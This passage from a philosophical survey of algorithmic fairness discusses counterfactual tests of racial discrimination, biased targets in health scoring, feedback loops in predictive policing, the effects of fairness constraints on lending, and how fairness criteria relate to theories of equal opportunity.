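In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) defends the experiments without claiming that anyone can change race alone. In a well-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with typically Black or typically white names, and the names affected how many employers called back. The researchers changed a signal of race, using names that people in a survey reliably linked to one race. They dropped some names, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were common among Black Americans but which respondents didn't identify as Black.

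Weinberger argues that race can be a social construct and still be distinct from its signals. He compares it to the value of an authentic painting, which is also a social construct. A researcher can change a painting's label to see what happens to the price, even though no one can turn a forgery into an original. He makes the same point about Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Lending a commoner a cape would show whether pedestrians defer to Royal status, though it wouldn't explain why Royals have that status.

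Researchers can sometimes use a signal of race without altering it. One study compared the racial mix of drivers whom police stopped by day and by night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, point out that courts could use such designs to establish or discredit claims of discrimination.

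Weinberger's approach works well for the two lenders. An auditor can change an applicant's recorded group and run both formulas again. The applicant's score falls from 1.2 to −0.8 under the formula that uses group and stays the same under the other. This test needs no model of how race affects people's lives, and the auditor can get results for both versions of the same application from an algorithm, but not from an employer.

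A lender could evade the test by replacing group with a feature that reveals it, such as the language applicants speak at home. The auditor would then have to change the language too. But poverty also carries information about group, and if the auditor changes that as well, both lenders fail the test. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on social and moral questions. He also limits his claims mainly to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, and says that proxies such as those used in redlining are harder cases. Algorithms discriminate largely through proxies, so much of Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to the cases that matter most for them.

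Even a simple case can have two plausible comparisons. Suppose an employer fires a man for marrying a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, but a woman married to a woman would have lost hers. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann and her co-authors, who discuss this case, that no neutral fact determines which comparison shows whether the man was fired because of his sex.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

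In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a counterfactual test that doesn't involve changing anyone's race. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers there. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more mistaken stops and arrests. Loi et al. nevertheless find the use of crime records less fair.

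Earlier criteria don't explain this reaction. Both systems have unequal error rates, and they would still seem different if the police matched their false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on crime records. Both also violate counterfactual fairness, because a neighbourhood with a different racial history would probably have had less crime. A path-specific criterion has trouble distinguishing them too, since the same unjust path, from segregation through poverty to crime, leads to both outputs.

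Evidence passes the proposed test if it would still indicate the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustices. Camera footage passes because it would still show who was at the scene, even if there were less crime to film. Past crime in a poor neighbourhood probably fails, because segregation and disinvestment concentrate crime there, and without them past crime would stop predicting future crime. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass, since crowds attract thieves in any society. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people.

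They argue that this avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the test changes unjust institutions and not race. A critic could say that injustice is too pervasive to imagine away. They answer that we can be confident that, in a just society, eyewitnesses would still recognise people but postcodes would predict loan repayment much less well. That answer is fair for clear cases like these.

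The test also gives a plausible result for the two lenders. Group membership fails the test if past discrimination explains why it predicts default. Poverty seems to pass, because people with little money would have trouble repaying loans even if no group were poorer than another. An auditor can reach this result without deciding whether poverty is a signal of race.

But the verdict on poverty depends on which injustices one removes. A society that protected everyone against medical bills and sudden unemployment might have few defaults among the poor. Someone who thinks justice requires such protection could conclude that poverty fails as well.

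The test also needs a rule for evidence that would be weaker in a just society but still useful. Suppose a prior arrest now raises the risk of rearrest by 30 percentage points and would raise it by 10 in a just society. Loi and colleagues say that crime records fail the test because their predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard the arrest fails too. But the arrest would still be evidence of risk in a just society, which is how they usually describe passing. This matters for COMPAS because they expect its predictors to lose their accuracy in a just society. Some probably would, but people also reoffend for reasons that have little to do with injustice, and no data show how much accuracy would remain.

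Even if a bank passes the test, people can still complain that it adds to an earlier injustice when it refuses a reliable woman because she is poor. Loi and colleagues recognise this kind of complaint and don't intend their test to replace it.

The test is most useful in Loi and colleagues' medical examples. Suppose a scarce drug helps 40% of patients with diabetes, 40% of patients in unstable housing, and 70% of other patients, and that injustice has made both conditions more common in one group. Judging by success rates alone, a hospital would have the same reason to put both kinds of patient last. But diabetes would interfere with the drug in any society, while unstable housing lowers the success rate because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store medicine. The housing evidence therefore fails the test, and Loi and colleagues take this as a reason to offer those patients transport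 and a place to live instead of withholding the drug.

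## How do scoring systems encode and amplify harm?

The criteria discussed so far apply to scores or decisions that already exist. Many of the best-known complaints about scoring systems concern earlier choices about what to predict and which records to use, or the later effects of the decisions, which change people's lives and create the next round of records. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund, brought these complaints to a wide audience in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016).

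### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil calls models "weapons of math destruction" if they are opaque to the people they score, operate on a large scale and do serious damage. Her opening case is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., whose principal and pupils' parents praised her. In 2011 the school district fired her and 205 other teachers for low evaluation scores. Half of Wysocki's score came from a "value-added" model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress on tests.

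Wysocki suspected that other teachers had cheated. Many of her pupils had arrived with excellent marks but struggled to read simple sentences, and test papers from their previous school contained an unusual number of corrected answers. If those marks were inflated, the pupils would have seemed to get worse under her. An official conceded that the corrections were "suggestive" but maintained that the district had treated her fairly.

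O'Neil also objects that a class of 25 or 30 is too small for such a calculation. Suppose pupils' yearly progress has a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The average for a class of 25 then has a standard deviation of 2 points from chance alone. If teachers' real effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half the variance in their scores comes from chance. Comparing error rates for Black and white teachers would not reveal this problem if bad luck affected both groups equally often.

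Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, written by a researcher who built such models for the district, acknowledges their weaknesses but disputes O'Neil's account of them. O'Neil's claim that the district could never learn whether its scores were right also goes too far. In 2017, Melinda Adnot, Thomas Dee, Veronica Katz and James Wyckoff found that pupils' test results improved when low-rated teachers left and others replaced them. The ratings therefore seem to have carried some information, though this doesn't show that Wysocki's was correct.

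O'Neil's most distinctive claim is that scores can help create the outcomes they predict. When employers check credit scores, someone with a low score has more trouble finding work, falls further behind on bills and ends up with an even lower score. She makes a similar argument about the LSI–R, a questionnaire that at least 24 American states used to assess prisoners. It asks about their first contact with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. In some states, judges consider the score when sentencing, so a high score can lead to a longer sentence. The prisoner then spends more time among other offenders and has a harder time finding work after release, which can make a new offence more likely.

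A risk score can be calibrated even when it helps cause the outcomes it predicts. Suppose two groups of prisoners would each reoffend at a rate of 30% after a short sentence, but a tool scores everyone in one group 0.5 and everyone in the other 0.3. Judges give the first group longer sentences, which raise its rate to 50%. The scores are now calibrated because the longer sentences raised reoffending to the predicted rate. To detect the original error, an auditor would need to know how often the first group would have reoffended after short sentences, which the records don't show. Research on whether prison increases reoffending is mixed, so it is uncertain how strong this effect is in real courts.

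In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect using records from public services. Families who pay for private treatment leave fewer such records, so the county has much more data on poor families. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about search engines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Fairness criteria for classifiers are of little help here, because the harm comes from how the results portray a group, not from a decision to grant or refuse someone something.

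### The wrong target

American health systems use risk scores to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

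The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted the next year's medical costs rather than illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

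To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
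| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these targets might look reasonable to a developer, but the share of Black patients selected nearly doubles from the first to the last.

The usual checks would have missed the problem. The original scores were roughly calibrated for cost. In the top 5%, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only for statistical parity might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and almost 18% of those above the cutoff, so the hospital was selecting them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. But in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, the Black share of those above it rose to 46.5%.

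Calibration does reveal the bias if the auditor measures it against illness. But this helps only an auditor who already doubts the choice of target and has independent health records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a newer method for choosing among possible targets, and tests it on this example with data from only 1,024 patients. The method can choose a better target only if someone has recorded data on it.

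The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell by 84%, without any fairness constraint. Even illness may not be the ideal target, since the sickest patients aren't always the ones a programme can help most.

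### Police records and patrols

A bad target can also get worse with use. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this possibility with PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur using only the type, place and time of past crimes. They ran its published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived.

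Drug use seemed to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas, and Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime, the forecasts concentrated even more heavily on the places police already visited.

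*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the loop mathematically. In a simplified version, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Each month, the department divides 1,000 patrols between the areas in proportion to the number of crimes patrols found in each the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B |
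|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 |

By the second month, the patrols match the crime rates. But area B now produces more records both because its crime rate is slightly higher and because it has extra patrols, and the department treats all the extra records as evidence of crime. After two years, more than 90% of the recorded crimes are in area B, about what the forecasts predicted, so the forecasts would look accurate if checked against police records.

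Ensign and colleagues proved that even if the department keeps all its old records, area B eventually gets every patrol, though with a difference this small the drift is then extremely slow. Under the remedy they found, if 90% of patrols go to one area, the department discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there before making the next forecast. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions.

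Including crimes that residents report makes the loop much weaker, because those records don't depend on where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, compared with the correct share of 52.4%. But residents' reports can also be skewed, and the remedy doesn't correct that.

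PredPol's defenders have emphasized this difference. The company told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it doesn't forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum and Isaac also had no actual PredPol forecasts to examine, as The Markup (2021) points out. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently, and that any model trained on unrepresentative records would have the same problem.

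The best field evidence comes from a randomized trial in Los Angeles, though two of its three authors helped to develop the forecasting method. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers received the algorithm's map of target areas with days when they received a human analyst's. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly learn about from victims. The ethnic mix of arrestees did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day.

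This is evidence against the claim that such forecasts make arrests more biased than existing practice. But the analysts' choices may have been biased too, and the trial had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest. It also couldn't measure a slow feedback loop well, because both kinds of day added to the same local crime records.

### Loans that lower a group's scores

A fairness constraint can itself cause harm later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt modelled how borrowers' credit scores change after a lender adopts one. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score and a default lowers it.

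In another version of the loan example, the risks and prices are the same, but group A has only 100 applicants and group B has 1,000. Repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default removes 150, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the risk of default is below one in three. With no constraint, the bank lends to the 25 low-risk applicants in group A. Twenty repay and five default, which raises the group's average score by 7.5 points.

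Under statistical parity, the bank lends to 75% of each group because it would rather make some bad loans to the small group than turn away good customers in the large one. Its borrowers include 50 high-risk applicants in group A. Twenty of them repay and 30 default, and group A's average score falls by 22.5 points. Equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve reliable people at the same rate in both groups, does slightly more damage in this example. The bank lends to about 57 of group A's high-risk applicants, and the group's average falls by about 27 points.

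Liu and colleagues showed that either fairness constraint can raise a group's credit scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on how risk is distributed. A constraint can help if the bank would otherwise refuse people whose scores would rise with a loan. An audit of this year's decisions can't distinguish these cases, since the bank satisfies the criterion in all of them. However, the model follows scores for only one step, and a credit score isn't the same as welfare. Someone who used a loan to keep a car and a job might think the loan was worth the risk.

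### Refused everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an algorithm's arbitrary mistakes are a moral concern when they exclude someone from an important opportunity, but need not be a moral problem in themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lender's data happen to include several defaulters called Jamila, so the model gives a reliable applicant with that name a bad score. She can go to another bank if only one uses the model, but she can't borrow at all if every bank uses it or trains its own model on the same data.

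Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one reliable applicant in ten billion will be refused by all ten, but if they all use the same model, one in ten will be. Each bank's error rates are the same in both cases, so auditing the banks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Hiring software raises the same worry. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says that more than 100 employers using its system rejected him. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to jointly pursue age discrimination claims against the company. Workday denies the claims, and the ruling did not decide whether its software discriminates.

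Employers can now also ask a language model to rank applicants. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several leading models résumés that differed in the apparent race and sex of the candidate. A simple instruction not to discriminate seemed to work in basic tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a rule to accept only the top 10%. The models then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. A 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, which used other models and a different method, found a strong preference for names associated with white people. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the setup, so an employer can't infer it from someone else's test but could find it by sending matched résumés through its own system.

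Another bias is harder to find by comparing groups. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported in 2025 that language models favor résumés they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. A test for statistical parity by race or sex would not detect this unless the groups used the tools at different rates. If one model dominated the market, people who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage almost everywhere. All three studies were experiments, and newer models may behave differently.

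A more basic problem is that hiring software may not measure anything relevant to the job. Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that vendors advertise bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict job performance. Passing a bias audit doesn't show that they do, since a tool that ranked people at random could also pass. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores candidates from videos, found that adding a bookshelf to the background of a video greatly raised the score.

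### No reasons and no appeal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It often made parents repay the full amount, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a small error or a missing document. A risk-scoring system helped officials choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Many parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and for years the courts gave them little help. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

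Formal criteria could have detected part of this. An auditor who compared how often the system selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, or changed the nationality field and ran the applications again, would have had good reason to object. But officials could have removed nationality, investigated both groups at the same rate, and still ruined innocent families without giving reasons. None of the criteria requires an explanation or an appeal. The scoring system also did not cause all of the harm, since the authority's harsh repayment demands came from law and policy.

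Narayanan groups the Dutch case with others in which the root problem was a lack of procedural protections. He thinks it has been much harder to get organisations to offer appeals than to correct statistical disparities, partly because appeals need staff and automation is supposed to save that expense. He says vendors promise full automation, but when mistakes emerge they point to fine print that requires a person to make the final decision.

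### Are human decisions any better?

Defenders of scoring systems can reply that people make the same mistakes. A recruiter can prefer familiar names, and a police chief can send patrols wherever last year's arrests were. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts working from the same records have often produced discriminatory policing too.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that human bias is harder to prove than algorithmic bias. A recruiter may not know why she rejected someone. An algorithm's designer has to choose what to predict and which data to use, and an investigator can examine those choices and test the resulting algorithm.

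In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues found the source of the algorithm's bias and measured the effect of changing it. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

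But the researchers could do this only because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which outsiders rarely get. The Markup notes that predictive policing software has had few independent reviews because its makers haven't released their raw data. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein accept that their argument depends on rules that make algorithms open to inspection. Without such rules, O'Neil's complaint about opacity still applies.

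The strongest evidence that an algorithm could improve on human decisions comes from a 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, with Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec, trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, they report that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. ("Crime" in the main results means failure to appear.)

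These figures come from a simulation, which mostly assumed that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. This could be wrong if judges jailed people because of something the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. As a check, the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. This required outcomes only for people who had been released, and the algorithm still did better than the judges. The check assumes that lenient and strict judges hear similar cases and are about equally good at noticing what the records omit.

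The simulation also assumes that the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail, but in practice judges decide whether to follow it. Research that Narayanan quotes found that after Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges were also more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail when the defendant was Black.

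Finally, the study compares the algorithm with judges' existing decisions but does not settle how much detention is justified. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied this question in 2022 by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different amounts of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is a grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

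## Which moral values could each criterion express?

Someone who calls a classifier unfair because it violates statistical parity relies on beliefs, not stated in the formula, about what the data describe and what people are owed. Someone with different beliefs would choose calibration or equalized odds instead.

### Two beliefs about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the features it can record. A college might want applicants with grit, but it can only record their answers to a survey about grit. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so proving that a procedure is fair requires assuming something about them.

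One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate, so the difference between any two people in the data is close to the true difference. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same mix of true qualities, so a large gap between them in the records must come from measurement error. "We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim that the decision-maker should treat the groups as equal even if they really differ, because the difference comes from things people couldn't control, such as the quality of their schools.

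The case for individual fairness is stronger if people's records are accurate, because a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will then treat similar people similarly. The case for statistical parity is stronger if the groups have the same mix of qualities, because they should then receive the same mix of decisions. Each rule does harm if its assumption is false. Parity would deny some members of a better-qualified group places they had earned, while individual fairness would carry any bias in the records into the decisions.

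More data of the same kind can't settle which assumption is true. In the loan example, half of group A and 30% of group B default. The groups may differ that much in reliability, or perhaps 30% of each would default on ordinary terms, but lenders charged group A higher interest, which pushed another 20% of that group into default. The bank's records would be identical in either case. A trial that offered both groups the same terms could help, as laboratory results helped show that medical costs were a poor measure of illness. But using laboratory results this way assumes that the tests measure illness equally well in both groups. And no trial could confirm the moral reading of "we're all equal", because it is a claim about which disadvantages to disregard.

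The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. If the real default rates on ordinary terms were 40% and 30%, the bank would be wrong either to accept its records as accurate or to treat the groups as equal. Trusting the records also doesn't settle the choice between calibration and equalized odds, since both use the recorded outcomes, and making that choice requires a view about what people are owed.

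### Theories of equal opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, look to theories of equality of opportunity for moral views that fairness criteria could express. Under these theories, unequal results are acceptable if people competed on fair terms, but the theories differ on which terms are fair.

Formal equality of opportunity requires employers, colleges and lenders to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues equate it with withholding the protected attribute. Formal equality of opportunity is a weak requirement, because an employer who demands a degree from everyone meets it even if prejudice keeps women out of universities. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, add that "relevant qualification" isn't a neutral idea, since an employer's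 picture of a good employee usually includes conforming to certain social norms.

John Rawls asked for more in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Economists write this as

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e),

where F is the distribution of how well people do, c and c′ are different circumstances of birth, and e stands for everything that may justifiably make a difference. They call e "effort", although it includes talent.

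The economist John Roemer objected that circumstances also affect effort. For example, someone whose school discouraged her will probably study less. So he proposed comparing people by their rank within their own group. Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's version compares Alice with Bob because they have equal education, while Roemer's compares her with Ben because each has the most education among applicants of their sex. Roemer's view is a form of luck egalitarianism, which holds that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose.

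To apply these theories to classifiers, Heidari and colleagues subtract what a person is due from what she gets. They then require that, among people who are equal in the relevant respects, this difference has the same distribution in every group. Different criteria follow from different views of what people get and what they are due.

| Criterion | What a person gets | What she is due | Theory |
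|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The decision | The same as everyone else | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | The decision | What her recorded outcome merits | Rawls |
| Predictive parity | The recorded outcome | What her prediction merits | Roemer |

On this account, a supporter of equalized odds must believe that everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan, and that the records correctly identify those people. A supporter of statistical parity must believe that all applicants have an equal claim, including those who would default. A supporter of predictive parity must believe that people should be held accountable for the risk they pose. Heidari and colleagues give the example of drunk driving, where the law punishes equally dangerous drivers alike even though few of them crash.

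The criteria match the theories of Rawls and Roemer only loosely. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that Rawls was concerned with whether people can develop their abilities from childhood onwards. A bank can equalize its error rates among adults without doing anything about that. The link between Roemer and predictive parity is weaker still. The proof treats everyone with the same prediction as having the same rank within their group. But in the loan example, the riskiest three quarters of group A get a high score and only the riskiest quarter of group B do, so people in the middle of the two groups have the same rank but different predictions.

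### Two theories at the bank

Suppose group A's scores are high because earlier lenders shut it out. Someone who thinks reliable people deserve loans will still want the bank to approve reliable applicants at the same rate in each group, which is equal opportunity. Someone who applies Roemer's idea directly will compare applicants by rank within their own group. For them, the safest quarter of group A should do as well as the safest quarter of group B, and the same holds at every other rank. The bank must then approve the same share of each group, which is statistical parity. The table shows the most profitable way to satisfy each criterion at the earlier prices, along with a policy that satisfies neither.

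| Policy | Refused in A | Refused in B | Reliable people refused in A | Reliable people refused in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 750 | 250 | 60% | 14% | $100,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 750 | 650 | 60% | 60% | $60,000 |
| Statistical parity | 750 | 750 | 60% | 71% | $50,000 |
| More loans for A until the bank breaks even | 417 | 250 | 33% | 14% | About $0 |

Each theory's policy is unfair by the other theory's standard. Under equal opportunity, the bank refuses 75% of group A and 65% of group B. Under statistical parity, the bank refuses reliable people in group B more often than reliable people in group A.

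Neither policy gives anyone in group A a loan they wouldn't otherwise have had. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Heidari and colleagues mention a common reply, which is to allow inequality whenever it makes the worst-off group better off.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, develop this line of thought with a welfare function,

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

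where uᵢ is how well person i does and wᵢ is how much society cares about her gains. Equal weights give the view of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Putting all the weight on whoever is worst off gives the function that economists name after Rawls. Someone who wants to give priority to the worse off, without ignoring everyone else, can choose weights in between. Hu and Chen prove that any set of classifications is the best one for some choice of weights, given a fixed budget. A critic can therefore ask a bank to defend the weights its decisions imply.

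They also prove that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups with fewer good decisions and the decision-maker worse off, and find cases of this in census data on men and women. The bank's move from no constraint to equal opportunity is close to such a case, since group B and the bank lose and nobody gains.

In the last row of the table, the bank spends its expected profit on loans to 333 high scorers in group A. This policy violates both criteria, yet someone who gives priority to group A could reasonably prefer it to either policy that satisfies one criterion. The main doubt is whether the loans would help group A, since about 200 of the 333 borrowers would default. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by its share of favourable decisions, but a better welfare function would also include the harm of defaulting.

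### What justifies a difference

A welfare function measures how much good decisions do. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, start instead from what entitles one person to more than another. Let U be the benefit or harm at stake, J whatever justifies giving people different amounts of it, and G a socially important group. Their principle requires that

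E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

for every value of j and every pair of groups. Equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. Luck can still favour some individuals. A procedure may turn out worse for people born on odd days, because birthdays don't shape how people treat one another.

If the benefit is the decision and the outcome justifies receiving it, the principle amounts to equalized odds. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari imagine a city that gives families money to keep children in school, where the children who deserve it are exactly those who would otherwise leave. Children who would leave should then have the same chance of getting the money whatever their race. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari accept the awkward consequence that, if Black children are more likely to leave school, those the city turns down will also be more likely to leave than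 the white children it turns down.

If the benefit is the outcome and the decision justifies it, the principle amounts to predictive parity. Their example is a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises the riskier ones not to race. The benefit is survival, and they suppose drivers who ignore the warning have a weaker claim to it. They concede that this is an unusual moral theory, chosen to produce the result, and that fairness may rarely require either criterion.

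At the bank, the benefit is the loan, so the conditions for predictive parity don't hold. If an applicant's reliability justifies a loan, the principle requires equalized odds. If low risk justifies it, people with the same risk should have the same chance of a loan, and a single threshold on accurate scores achieves that whatever the error rates. The principle clarifies the earlier dispute over error rates but can't resolve it. If a loan that ends in default harms the borrower, the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome, and the principle requires neither criterion.

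### Estimating what people deserve

When a bank trains its classifier on past approvals, those approvals may also reflect discrimination by the lenders who made them. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) propose instead predicting the decision each applicant deserved, which they call the "desert decision".

Nobody recorded that decision, so they infer it from three main assumptions. First, among people with the same relevant features, what people deserve doesn't depend on their group. Second, lenders sometimes refuse deserving people from the disadvantaged group and approve undeserving people from the advantaged one, but never the reverse. Third, at least one feature affects what people deserve without affecting how often lenders treat them unfairly.

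Suppose that feature is a clean payment record. Among otherwise similar applicants, lenders approved 90% of advantaged people with a clean record and 70% of those without one. For disadvantaged people, the figures were 60% and 30%. Under the assumptions, these figures are possible only if 80% of people with a clean record and 40% of the others deserved a loan in each group. Lenders must have refused a quarter of the deserving disadvantaged applicants and approved half of the undeserving advantaged ones.

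This is a clever way to estimate discrimination that nobody recorded, but the estimate would be wrong if, for example, lenders were also more prejudiced against people with missed payments. Zhang and colleagues offer methods for checking how much such failures matter.

Their idea of desert is also narrow. In their loan example, desert depends on income, debts and overdue payments, so someone whose income is lower because employers discriminated against her counts as less deserving of a loan. This is close to formal equality of opportunity, and Roemer would reject it.

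### Standing and domination

All these theories concern how much of something each person gets. Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another. In a society of equals, nobody can dominate others or treat them as inferiors.

Two banks could produce the same loan table but treat their applicants differently. One explains its rules and respects all its applicants. The other makes members of group A answer humiliating questions and lets its staff change the terms of their loans at will. Comparing approval rates or error rates would not distinguish the banks, because the wrong is in how the second bank uses its power.

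A relational egalitarian can still care about rates. If the police stop one group far more often than another, they mark members of the first group as suspects, and equal rates might help to end that. The same gap in who sees a shoe advertisement would probably not matter. On this view, a gap matters when it helps to keep a group in an inferior position, which depends on the group's history and the institution involved.

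### Starting from injustice

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) questions the method behind most of the criteria, in which researchers imagine how decisions would look in a fair world, measure how far a classifier departs from that, and reduce the gap. Political philosophers use the term "ideal theory" for reasoning from a picture of a perfectly just society. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise finds that recent criteria largely follow this approach.

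The same gap can have many causes, and closing it may not make anything more just. Even if nobody would take race into account in a perfectly just society, ending affirmative action now may not bring that society closer. The parity policy in the table has a similar fault. It produces the approval rates one might expect without past discrimination, but does so by refusing 500 more people in group B. Ideal theorists also tend to assume that everyone else does their duty. If the government ought to repair group A's losses and doesn't, the criteria don't determine how much of that duty falls on the bank.

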